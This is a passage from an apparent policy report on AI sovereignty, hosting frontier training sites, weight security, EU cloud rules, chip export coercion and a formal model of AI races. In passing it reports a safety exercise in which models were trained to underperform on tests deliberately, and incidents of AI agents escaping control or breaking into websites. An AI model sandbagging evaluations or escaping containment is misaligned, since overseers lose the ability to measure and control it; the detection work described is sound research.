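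Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) of the Tony Blair Institute similarly argue in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* that most countries will gain far more from using AI widely than from training their own frontier models. They think governments need some domestic computing for hospitals, defence and other essential services, but that people often exaggerate how much. In their view, a country that refuses the best foreign models to be independent may end up weaker, because its companies and public services will fall behind. The institute is not neutral, since it has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle rents computing to AI developers.

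The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) calls for a British national laboratory that would work on open-source AI instead of trying to match the American developers. Other countries could use whatever it published.

According to the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty*, governments are on track to spend more than $1 trillion by 2030 on chips, data centres and models of their own. The article recommends becoming indispensable in one part of the industry instead, as the Netherlands did with ASML's chip-making machines. Its main reason is that money cannot buy experience. TSMC's new chip factories in Arizona will be a generation behind its Taiwanese ones when fully operational, and China has spent $150 billion, partly on failed attempts to copy ASML's technology.

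This evidence is about chips, and models may be different. China is several generations behind in chipmaking machines, but its best AI models are only months behind the American ones. Researchers can take what they know to a new employer, and anyone can study a published model, whereas a chip factory depends on thousands of suppliers and years of practice. Being indispensable did not help the Netherlands keep access either, as Dutch customers lost Fable 5 on the same night as everyone else.

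Some of the money for a national model could also go to companies that solve specific problems for the state. Britain has a £180 million programme for this, and the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* names the first two winners. One will help the armed forces run AI at the front, and the other aims to make the government's computing cheaper. A minister can check within a year or two whether either product works, but would have to commit most of the money for a frontier model before knowing whether it worked.

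### Does building a model teach a government to regulate?

These arguments omit the regulatory reason for building a model, which is that officials cannot oversee a technology they have never worked with. Building one might teach officials how developers make decisions, what records they keep and where they might cut corners.

Some of this knowledge would be useful at once. The EU's AI Office relies on developers to declare how much computing they used. Suppose Tarnmoor declares 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. Engineers who have trained a language model know a rule of thumb, that the total is about six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. If other documents show that Tarnmoor's model has 200 billion active parameters and that the company trained it on 15 trillion tokens, then:

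6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

That is twice what Tarnmoor declared. An official who knew the rule would ask for chip-hours and electricity bills. She could learn the rule from a small training run or a textbook.

South Korea's competition also gave its officials practice in judging a model's origins. To exclude Naver's model, they had to decide what counts as building a model from scratch and examine where its parts came from. A regulator faces much the same questions when a company claims that its product is only a minor change to somebody else's model.

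Researchers learn much less about the dangers of a frontier model by studying a weaker one. For example, they cannot learn how a frontier model finds software flaws from a model that cannot find them. Lumen Sovereign may be a partial exception, because Cosine wants it to do long coding tasks and help test computer systems for weaknesses. Its engineers will have to isolate it from the internet during training, which OpenAI failed to do with its agents. But Lumen Sovereign would be less capable than those agents, so the methods that contain it might not contain a more capable one.

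The knowledge would also go to the engineers who train the model, such as Cosine's engineers working on Lumen Sovereign, rather than to the officials who might regulate Anthropic or OpenAI. According to the British government's announcement of the programme, the state gets a right of first refusal on future investments in some of the companies, but the announcement mentions no right for officials to watch the training. A government could make this access a condition of its next award of computing time, at the cost of a few salaries.

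A large national project might even leave the regulator with fewer experts. At Leicht's average of $3.3 million a year, the new company would pay its technical staff many times what a public body can offer. It would first want to hire people who already understand frontier models, and in Britain many of them work for the AI Security Institute.

The institute is the obvious alternative to learning by building a model. Its staff study the strongest models, including Fable 5 before its launch, at a small fraction of the cost of making one. In October the British government gave it another £120 million, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts more than £415 million for AI security in the same package, against £140 million for Sovereign AI. Leicht's budget is about 3,000 times the institute's increase. A further £40 million will set up a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents escape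 control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit may learn more about such agents from one real incident than from a weaker model that never escapes control.

Testing has gaps, however, because the institute depends on what developers choose to show it. A national model would not close them, because building Lumen Sovereign would not give British officials the right to see Anthropic's training records.

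A testing institute can also train models itself, without trying to compete with anyone. In 2025 researchers from the British institute ran an exercise in which one team trained some models to underperform deliberately on tests and another team tried to identify them. Training the suspect models a little further was the most reliable way to reveal what they could really do. This requires access to the weights, or at least permission to retrain the model, so regulators now have a practical reason to ask developers for both.

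Exercises like this need only modest computing. Cosine's entire allocation was worth millions of pounds, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026). For about the same sum, an institute could take its own staff through a complete training run, from collecting the data to testing the finished model, and then discard it.

Officials could also learn by working alongside a company. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) recommends that Britain restructure its partnerships with AI companies around joint development and knowledge transfer. American developers would probably not let officials join their most secret work, but a government offering land, electricity or large contracts could ask for some joint work as well as a discount.

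Countries can also learn from each other's models. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters that they trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, training took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold but roughly nine times the estimate for Lumen Sovereign. The Swiss published the weights, the training code and details of the data, so a regulator in Dublin or Canberra can study how they built the model without having paid for it.

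## Does hosting make a country safer and more independent?

Governments also hope that onshoring will make their countries safer and less dependent on others. A data centre can advance one of these goals while setting back the other. An American training site in Queensland would give Australia something to bargain with, but it would also give a hostile state a reason to spy on Queensland or attack it.

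### Four risks, seen from both sides

In August 2026, Brookings examined what the United States risks when its developers build frontier data centres abroad. It named four dangers: theft or sabotage, orders from a foreign government, dependence on the host, and physical attack. A country that wants to host the data centres would see each of these differently. The paper is the start of a nine-month project with funding from Google's charitable arm. It does not yet estimate how likely any of the four dangers is.

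| Risk to the United States | What the host gains | What the host takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Spies steal the weights or sabotage the site | Closer work with American security agencies | Secrets that powerful states want |
| The host orders the company to disclose data or change its operations | The power to inspect and compel | Pressure from Washington not to use that power |
| American developers come to rely on the site | Bargaining power | Heavy demands on electricity, water and land |
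| An enemy attacks the site | Perhaps a promise of American protection | A target to defend |

Hosting frontier AI development gives a country more power to regulate it, but the US government sees that power as a risk that a foreign government could give developers orders. An Australian law that let inspectors into a training site, for example, would please Australian regulators and worry American officials. The US government also controls exports of the chips the site would need, so it could ask the host to limit its powers before approving any shipments.

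Brookings cautiously compares dependence on foreign training sites with dependence on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If training sites that take years to replace became concentrated abroad, the United States might have to promise to defend them. A small host country could welcome that promise, but Bahrain has hosted the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet for decades, and this did not protect the data centre there.

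### The strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iran responded to an American military operation with drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Amazon confirmed that the strikes damaged buildings and interrupted power. Its fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. If so, Bahrain was attacked because of work that Amazon, a foreign investor there, did for the American military.

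The strikes hit commercial cloud sites, so they are better evidence that data centres have become targets in war than that frontier AI attracts attacks. A training site would probably be a more tempting target, because so much of a developer's computing sits in one place. Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline without hitting the chips, by damaging the cooling, transformers or generators. At Leicht's prices, a gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion, while common estimates put Iran's attack drones at tens of thousands of dollars each. The owner can build underground, reinforce the walls, jam drones and install air defences, but these measures are expensive and may not stop repeated swarms or an attack on the power supply.

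The frontier projects that the United States announced with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 are much larger than anything Iran hit. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, both state-backed companies, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. By Leicht's ratio of chips to power, 35,000 chips would need 60 to 70 megawatts, while OpenAI's cluster in Abu Dhabi is meant to reach a gigawatt. Five months after the strikes, Brookings still described the two countries' frontier sites as something that might be built.

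Distance gives Australia, Canada and Norway some protection that Bahrain lacks, but it would help less in a war between the United States and China. Australian defence analysts have long assumed that an enemy would attack the Pine Gap intelligence base in such a war, and a large training site could also become a target.

### Protecting the weights from a foreign state

A thief who copies the weights gets what the developer paid to build, and the developer may not notice because copying damages nothing. RAND's 2024 scale of protection describes the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop at each level.

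| Level | Attacker | Resources RAND assumes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or a disloyal insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

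Up to SL3, a developer mostly has to apply familiar security measures thoroughly. It keeps the weights on a few closely guarded systems, cuts the number of people who can access them, watches for disloyal staff and pays outsiders to try to break in. SL4 and SL5 also require isolated networks, hardware that decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, and confidence that nobody tampered with the equipment before it arrived. RAND judged that SL5 was out of reach in 2024 and would take years to reach.

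One such measure limits how fast data can leave the site. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits in total. Over an ordinary fast connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy the weights in 13 minutes. If the hardware let out only one megabit a second, the same theft would take 93 days, even if the thief used the whole connection and nobody noticed. By Leicht's estimate, the model would no longer be at the frontier by then.

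Such a limit would disrupt a training site less than one that serves millions of users. But it would stop the developer from sending a copy of the half-trained model abroad every day, which the developer would want to do if it feared that the host might halt the run. Good security would therefore give the host more leverage in a dispute, and the developer or its home government might insist on an exception.

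Among countries without a frontier developer of their own, Britain and Australia have the best chance of reaching RAND's SL5 security level, because their intelligence agencies already share secrets with the American ones. A country without capable agencies would have to rely on American help, which would give the Americans a large say in who could enter the site, including the host's own inspectors. Even in a trusted host country, a regulator would want to add evaluators, which conflicts with RAND's advice to have fewer people near the weights. The evaluators could work under guard on the developer's machines, without being able to take a copy away.

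Each new site that holds the weights also adds a place to steal them from. If a developer has three sites, each with a 2 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 6 per cent. A fourth site raises it to nearly 8 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and the risk would fall if the new site replaced a less secure one. Good security at a site in Queensland would not protect Australians if someone stole the same weights from a site in Texas.

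Thieves might also want the chips. Brookings notes that people can smuggle standalone Nvidia chips such as the H100, while the Cerebras WSE-3, a chip the size of a dinner plate, is much harder to steal.

### Neighbours, power and water

American companies have reasons to accept these risks and build abroad. In some parts of the United States, a large data centre waits years for a grid connection. Permits and shortages of equipment and skilled builders cause further delays. Residents object that data centres use a lot of electricity, water and land but create few jobs. Some counties have imposed moratoriums on new data centres. According to Brookings, legislators of both parties in several states support statewide moratoriums, and some governors are turning to new taxes on data centres' energy use. November's ballot measures added more restrictions.

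This pressure may be weaker than a would-be host hopes. The United States still connects new data centres to power faster than most countries. Developers there are also building power plants next to their data centres, which lets them avoid waiting for a grid connection, although they then compete for gas turbines. President Trump's threatened tax on data centres abroad would give them another reason to stay.

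The computing that moves abroad may also not be the kind a regulator wants to host. Companies prefer to run inference near users so that answers arrive faster, but they can train models almost anywhere. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that from 2027 inference will use more energy than training. It also cites a study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear. If McKinsey is right, much of the construction abroad will be for inference, which gives a host less bargaining power.

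Residents of other countries can object too. In 2024, data centres used 22 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity, and for several years the grid operator in effect stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In Norway, where Tarnmoor rents its training site, a one-gigawatt data centre running all year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours, about 6 per cent of the country's electricity. Norwegian households would notice if this raised their bills, while most of the profit would go to Tarnmoor's shareholders. A government could make the company pay for new power stations, as Australia plans to, but a developer in a hurry might then choose a country without this requirement.

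### Where a foreign government could stop a national model

A national model avoids some of these problems because no foreign developer owns its weights. A government that pays for one usually wants independence, but the supply chain limits how much independence it can buy.

Even Apertus, a Swiss model that is about as independent as any, was trained on a Swiss supercomputer whose chips Nvidia designed in California and TSMC made in Taiwan. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon with lithography machines from ASML, which gets their light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego.

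| Link | Who could cut it | What would happen to a model already running |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design, mostly American | The US government, by refusing export licences | It would keep running, but its owner could buy no more advanced chips |
| Chip manufacture in Taiwan | Taiwan, or China by a blockade | The same, and most other buyers would suffer too |
| Memory chips, mostly from South Korea | South Korea | The same |
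| Dutch lithography machines | The Netherlands, or the United States through American parts | Little at first; chip factories could not expand |
| Rented cloud service, mostly American | The US government, by an order to the provider | It could stop within hours |
| Published weights that the project started from | Nobody, once someone has a copy | Nothing |

How quickly a cut-off takes effect matters as much as who controls it. If the United States stopped selling chips to a country whose national model helps doctors write up their notes, the doctors might not notice for years. But if the country were trying to keep up with the frontier, it would fall behind at once. At the growth rate Egan gives, its share of the world's AI computing would shrink by about two-thirds each year.

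A government can protect itself against the quickest cut-off by owning its machines and keeping a copy of all the software they need, though it would still miss later security updates. These steps cost much less than making chips and would have been enough against an order like the one on Fable 5, if the government had a usable model, either its own or a downloaded one.

Companies can restrict access to their models without a government order. A frontier project would need AI agents to write much of its code, and Leicht reports that Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival frontier models. He proposes signing a large contract with OpenAI before Washington realises that the project might succeed, which would make the project dependent at first on a company it is meant to replace.

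*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, reports that experts at a June workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Stanford widely saw full self-sufficiency as unfeasible. The memo suggests that countries really want "AI agency", the ability to make and carry out their own choices. To get it, they would combine guaranteed access to foreign models with some capacity at home in case the guarantee fails.

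### Leicht's plan to deter a chip cut-off

Leicht's $500 billion project would need about 3 million American-designed chips, and he thinks the United States could easily stop the sale. The US government has the legal power to block it, one American company dominates the supply, and American buyers would gladly take the chips instead. He also thinks the government might keep allowing sales to China while blocking sales to American allies, because it fears that a ban would push China into making its own chips.

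His answer is a counter-threat, which he calls a "coercion shield". If the United States blocked the chips, the coalition behind the project would restrict things that American AI depends on:

- ASML's most advanced lithography machines;
- certain raw materials;
- memory chips, if South Korea and Japan had joined.

Leicht aims the threat at Nvidia as much as at the government. Nvidia cannot sell chips that nobody can make, so he expects it to lobby Washington to allow the sale. The coalition would ask only that the United States keep selling a product it already sells. Officials who expected the project to fail anyway might prefer to tolerate it.

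The logic fits in one line. Let G be what the United States would gain by stopping the project, C the cost of the coalition's retaliation, and p the chance that the coalition would really retaliate, as Washington sees it. The threat works if

pC > G

Suppose stopping the project is worth $50 billion to Washington and retaliation would cost the United States $400 billion. The threat works if Washington puts the chance of retaliation above one in eight. If South Korea and Japan stay out and the cost falls to $100 billion, Washington must put the chance above one in two for the threat to work.

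The threat would also be weakest when the project most needed protection, because G, the value to Washington of stopping the project, would grow as the project succeeded. A government that dismisses a European laboratory in its first year may be alarmed by it in its third. If G reached $200 billion, the larger coalition could deter Washington only if its threat had a better than even chance of being believed, and the smaller coalition could not deter Washington at all.

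Several things could also lower p. Washington could offer one member, such as Britain, data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving the coalition. Retaliation would hurt the coalition too, because ASML's machines go largely to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, including those that would make the project's own chips. The United States could respond by withholding the American parts that ASML needs. If the coalition carried out its threat, American companies would look for other suppliers. The Stanford memo warns that such leverage loses value over time and that a country may be able to use it only once.

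Leicht calls the plan "a highly risky bet" because it would use up bargaining power that could otherwise get these countries secure access to American models. But he thinks the project would collapse without it. If he is right, a middle power must choose between using its strongest leverage to protect a model that does not exist yet and using it to secure access to existing ones.

### The EU's four levels of independence

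The EU has begun with the smaller question of how much independence each public service needs. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would sort the cloud services that public bodies buy into four "Union assurance levels". Three companies from outside the EU control more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered.

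| Level | Main requirements | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customers' data are in the EU | The provider assesses itself |
| 2 | The staff who run the service are in the EU too; a foreign-owned provider must guard against foreign access to data and foreign sanctions | Independent audit |
| 3 | The provider is under European control, or comes from an approved country | Independent audit |
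| 4 | No foreign country or company controls the provider or its software | Independent audit |

Level 1 is mostly about location, so the large American cloud companies should be able to meet it. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* reports that, on the Commission's assumptions, about 70 per cent of existing public-sector work would fall under it. Level 4, the hardest, requires the provider to show that nobody outside the EU controls how its software is designed, developed or maintained, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). The Commission expects only about 1 per cent of public services to need level 4, so the dispute will mostly be over the remaining 30 per cent or so, at levels 2 and 3.

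At level 3, the Commission could approve a foreign country's providers if the country met six conditions. Among other things, the country's laws must not let it force a provider to disrupt service or obey an embargo that European law does not recognise, and it must have no measures that hold back the provider's most advanced technology. The Fable 5 order would be hard to reconcile with the technology condition. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen has said that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach" for American companies, according to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*.

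Governments would choose the level for each activity by asking how sensitive the data is and what would happen if a foreign state read it or the service stopped. A town library's catalogue might need level 1, a public water company's control system level 2 or 3, and a defence ministry's plans level 4. Governments would reassess the levels every two years, and the Commission could overrule a choice it considered too weak. A public body that had to change provider would get up to 12 months. It could ignore the required level if no suitable service existed or the cost was disproportionate. This exception may be large while few European providers reach the upper levels.

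The groups that consider the proposal discriminatory are mostly non-European, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report for the advocacy group Open Future, Irion and her co-author argue that it will probably preserve the status quo. They object that the Commission treats dependence as a problem of information security, when the declared aim is to open the market to more providers. The Commission's own estimates support their view, since most public work could stay with American companies that keep the data in Europe. But protecting the most sensitive third of public work makes sense if the aim is to keep hospitals and police forces running during a dispute with Washington.

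Even so, the move will take time. The EU aims to adopt the law in late 2027. Governments would then have a year for their assessments, so some public bodies might not have to move before late 2029.

The levels also don't cover the deeper parts of the supply chain. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* that the EU makes less than 10 per cent of the world's semiconductors. Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems would have to give some credit for European hardware, but it could not decide the contract. Even a level 4 data centre will probably contain American-designed chips. A ministry that rented space in one could run a published model there without fear that an order to its provider would switch the model off. It could run a model like Fable 5 there only if Anthropic supplied a copy and the US government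 allowed it.

The same proposal aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Governments would mark out zones for data centres and decide on permits there within 12 months. They would have to allocate these zones without discrimination, so American companies could build much of the new capacity. The expansion would put more machines within reach of European inspectors, but the proposal gives inspectors no new powers over how a developer trains its models.

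## Would more host countries make international cooperation easier?

Hosting could help with diplomacy as well as with regulation at home. If several countries agreed to limit risky training runs, each would want proof that the others were complying. A host state's own inspectors could help provide that proof, and the host could admit foreign inspectors, which a country can do only for sites on its own territory. But each country that gains a frontier developer becomes another competitor and another government that has to agree.

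### What a host brings to a negotiation

Suppose Canada, where Tarnmoor has its legal seat, and Kenya, which has only users, join talks on limiting training runs. Canada can offer to delay Tarnmoor's next run if other countries delay theirs, then pass a law that binds Tarnmoor's directors to that promise. Norway, where Tarnmoor trains its models, can let foreign inspectors into the data centre. Kenya can sign the same treaty, but it has no training runs to delay, so its signature does not change what any developer does.

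In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report such incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. Washington could not have warned Australia about the Medicare breach until OpenAI had noticed it.

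A host's promise may also be short-lived. President Trump, for example, revoked the Biden-era duty to report large training runs. Other governments would have more reason to trust a promise if the host's legislature had made it law.

Countries can have bargaining power without hosting a developer. Belfield points out that American allies control much of the chip supply chain. If the United States shut them out of a national AI project, they could threaten to build a joint one, using Dutch machines, East Asian chips, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Belfield doubts the threat is fully credible, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China.

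### A model of the race

The worry about extra competitors has a mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has four other variables:

- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ shows how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
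- e is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team does not care who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of precautions, s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, set by its own precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster. The width of the capability range is µ. If µ is 1, a team that goes from full precautions to none gains as much as it would by moving from the bottom of the range to the top. If µ is 8, it gains as much as it would by moving an eighth of the way.

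In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team. But it has also made a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

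se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams would each take full precautions, and there would be no risk of disaster. With ten teams, each would have only one chance in ten of winning, and so little to lose by taking fewer precautions. Each would choose a safety level of s = 0.2, which gives an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 0.5, the chances of disaster are:

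| What each team knows | µ = 1, 2 teams | µ = 1, 10 teams | µ = 8, 2 teams | µ = 8, 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 83% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 82% | 6% | 26% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and with ten teams the winner is unlikely to be weak.

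The results on information are less intuitive, because the race is safest when nobody knows how capable any team is. When everyone knows, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the runner-up, Δ:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.4 and runs a 60 per cent risk. It cuts its precautions just enough that the runner-up could win only by building something too dangerous to make winning worthwhile. Extra teams tend to shrink the lead, which pushes the leader to take more risk.

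The level of enmity between teams matters as much as the number of teams. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability and µ = 1, two teams with enmity e = 1 face a 50 per cent risk, while three teams with e = 0.5 face 33 per cent. A third host country could therefore make the race safer if it made the rivals much less hostile, though a new competitor seems unlikely to have that effect.

### How well the model fits host countries

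The model's variable is the number of teams, and a country can become a host without adding a team. If Anthropic moved to London, there would be three countries with frontier developers but no more developers than before. The move might still raise the enmity between developers if the British and American governments began to treat each other's companies as strategic rivals.

The race model also fits poorly when a country's own AI is far behind. It draws every team's capability from the same range, so any newcomer might win, but Britain's Lumen Sovereign has far too little computing power to do so. When everyone knows the ranking, a team in last place doesn't affect the risk because it doesn't change the leader's lead over the runner-up. For the same reason, Britain could not get much in return for offering to delay Lumen Sovereign. Leicht's $500 billion developer would give its members something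 to trade, but only by becoming a serious competitor.

Real developers also release one AI system after another and can learn from accidents short of a catastrophe, such as the hacks of July 2026. The theoretical model includes no government that could set minimum precautions.

Inspections can be compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. The dangerous knowledge in their model is about capability, and inspectors could check precautions without revealing it. Belfield's cryptographic chip checks would keep secrets in this way. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and they suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would choose alone.

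### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

To make agreements of this kind, Belfield proposes three institutions, which would grow slowly out of existing ones.

| Institution | Model | Task | What it needs from host states |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Set safety standards, check compliance and share the benefits of AI | Domestic rules for large training runs, and access for inspectors |
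| Secure Chips Agreement | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Keep advanced chips out of countries that do not meet the agency's standards | Certification by the agency, and tracking of chips |
| Allied partnership | The F-35 fighter programme | Train frontier models jointly | American sites and security, with money and expertise from allies and companies |

The agency would first compare developers' promises with testers' findings. Later it would monitor chips remotely, and eventually send inspectors to the largest data centres. To avoid exposing the developer's secrets, the inspectors might check only a few randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment.

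Countries would probably take years to agree on site inspections. The IAEA dates from 1957 but adopted its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s. Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against a plan to verify the ban on biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. AI developers have similar secrets to protect.

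Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. It could then stop the allies from undercutting each other's rules, but it could not verify a slowdown between the United States and China, the two countries at the frontier.

The chip agreement would depend mostly on countries without a frontier developer. Apart from the United States, the important members would be the chip suppliers Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They could refuse to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracted developers by offering weak rules, and its developers would soon fall behind. Reports from only six companies would be enough to start a register of who owns the chips. Future chips might be designed not to start a large training run until several governments had approved it.

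Belfield expected in 2024 that the United States would keep its strict controls on chip exports, but it has since loosened them for China. If a country can buy chips without meeting the agency's standards, it has less reason to meet them. Countries that the agreement excludes might also resent it, as some resent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for letting a few states keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to others.

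### Sharing one laboratory

Countries could avoid racing each other by developing a model together. People often cite CERN as a precedent. Twelve European countries founded the physics laboratory near Geneva in 1954 because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them, much as frontier training is for most countries today. CERN also grew one machine at a time, so its members did not have to commit all the money at the start.

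CERN is an imperfect comparison because its research has little military use, which lets rival states work together there. A frontier model could have military uses, and spies could steal it. Belfield therefore thinks a joint US-Chinese laboratory is neither feasible nor desirable.

CERN's model also has a drawback for regulators. Under its 1955 agreement with Switzerland, Swiss officials may enter the premises only with the director-general's consent. If a joint AI laboratory had the same status, its host would lose the inspection power that made hosting attractive. The members would have to write inspection rights into the founding treaty.

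Belfield prefers a model like the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with money and parts from its allies. The frontier data centres would be in the United States, under American security. Members could decide by consensus, by majority or with votes weighted by financial contribution, but Belfield expects the United States to reject any system that risked deadlock or let others outvote it. Allies would more likely have a right to be consulted, and could withdraw if they disagreed with a decision. They would help pay for a frontier developer without hosting it, so their regulators would have no site to inspect.

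The partnership could still help with verification. A secret training run would be hard to start if several governments had to be told about it, and the partners could share edited risk assessments with China. The partnership might eventually get the newest chips first, which would draw private developers in. Belfield estimates that this could reduce about four frontier projects to one. The racing model supports such a merger, but it would give one organisation a great deal of power. Belfield ranks this option last for feasibility, behind a purely private project and a purely national one.

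The EU, Canada and Australia would own Leicht's coalition developer, without the United States. Leicht expects hard bargaining over where to base the company and would spread it over several cities so that it does not depend on a single jurisdiction. Part of it would then be outside each host government's reach, as with Tarnmoor.

Only the coalition's members would have full votes. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access to the models. Each member would appoint a senior politician as a "project czar". The czar would tell the company when it was about to cross one of the government's firm limits, and tell the government when it was getting in the company's way. The same official would therefore both promote the project and pass on safety objections to it.

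The members would worry most that one of them might leave, perhaps after an attractive offer from Washington. Leicht proposes making them commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in a form they cannot take back, so that a member that left early would lose its stake. This would help hold the coalition together, but it would also make a slowdown harder to accept. A government with $50 billion locked into the project would lose money for every month that an international agreement delayed the next model.

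Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) addresses the same problems with a less ambitious plan. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share some training runs and concentrate on AI for industry. Members would get access in return for their contributions, and large spending decisions would need a supermajority. If ten members had equal votes and the threshold were three-quarters, three members would be needed to block a decision, compared with one under a unanimity rule.

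Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a company responsible for building the aircraft and customers who placed binding orders, with Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and nobody in charge of a product. EU countries still compete over where to put new computing facilities, so they might spend a joint laboratory's first years arguing about its location.

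Washington may object as well. In August, Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter warning that signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains, could not also join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Reuters could not establish whether or when the department would send it. The immediate target seems to be a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, but Brookings notes that the wording could also cover a project among American allies.

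### Pacing the frontier

Calls for a slowdown reached the leading developers in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate on the speed of progress, and that countries cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and both companies committed to hosting the evaluators.

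Coordination would be easiest among American developers, because one government has authority over all of them. But the US government cannot order a Chinese developer to slow down, and a pause by American companies alone would shrink their lead. President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

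He and President Xi Jinping did agree to keep talking. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet by November, and a separate channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both but called them a dialogue and a channel on AI (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the channel had no starting date and neither side had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

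On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. Trump and Xi were to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, and to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Shared testing methods would be a small step towards the common standards that Belfield wants. But nothing on Bessent's list would limit how fast either country develops its models. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, he said, but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. In the racing model, a leader takes the most risk when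 its lead is narrow and well known.

The channel may also be of little help to other countries. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either of the two countries. An agent that broke into an Australian site would not meet that test, so Australia would still depend on the developer or Washington to tell it about the break-in.

### Two hosts or ten?

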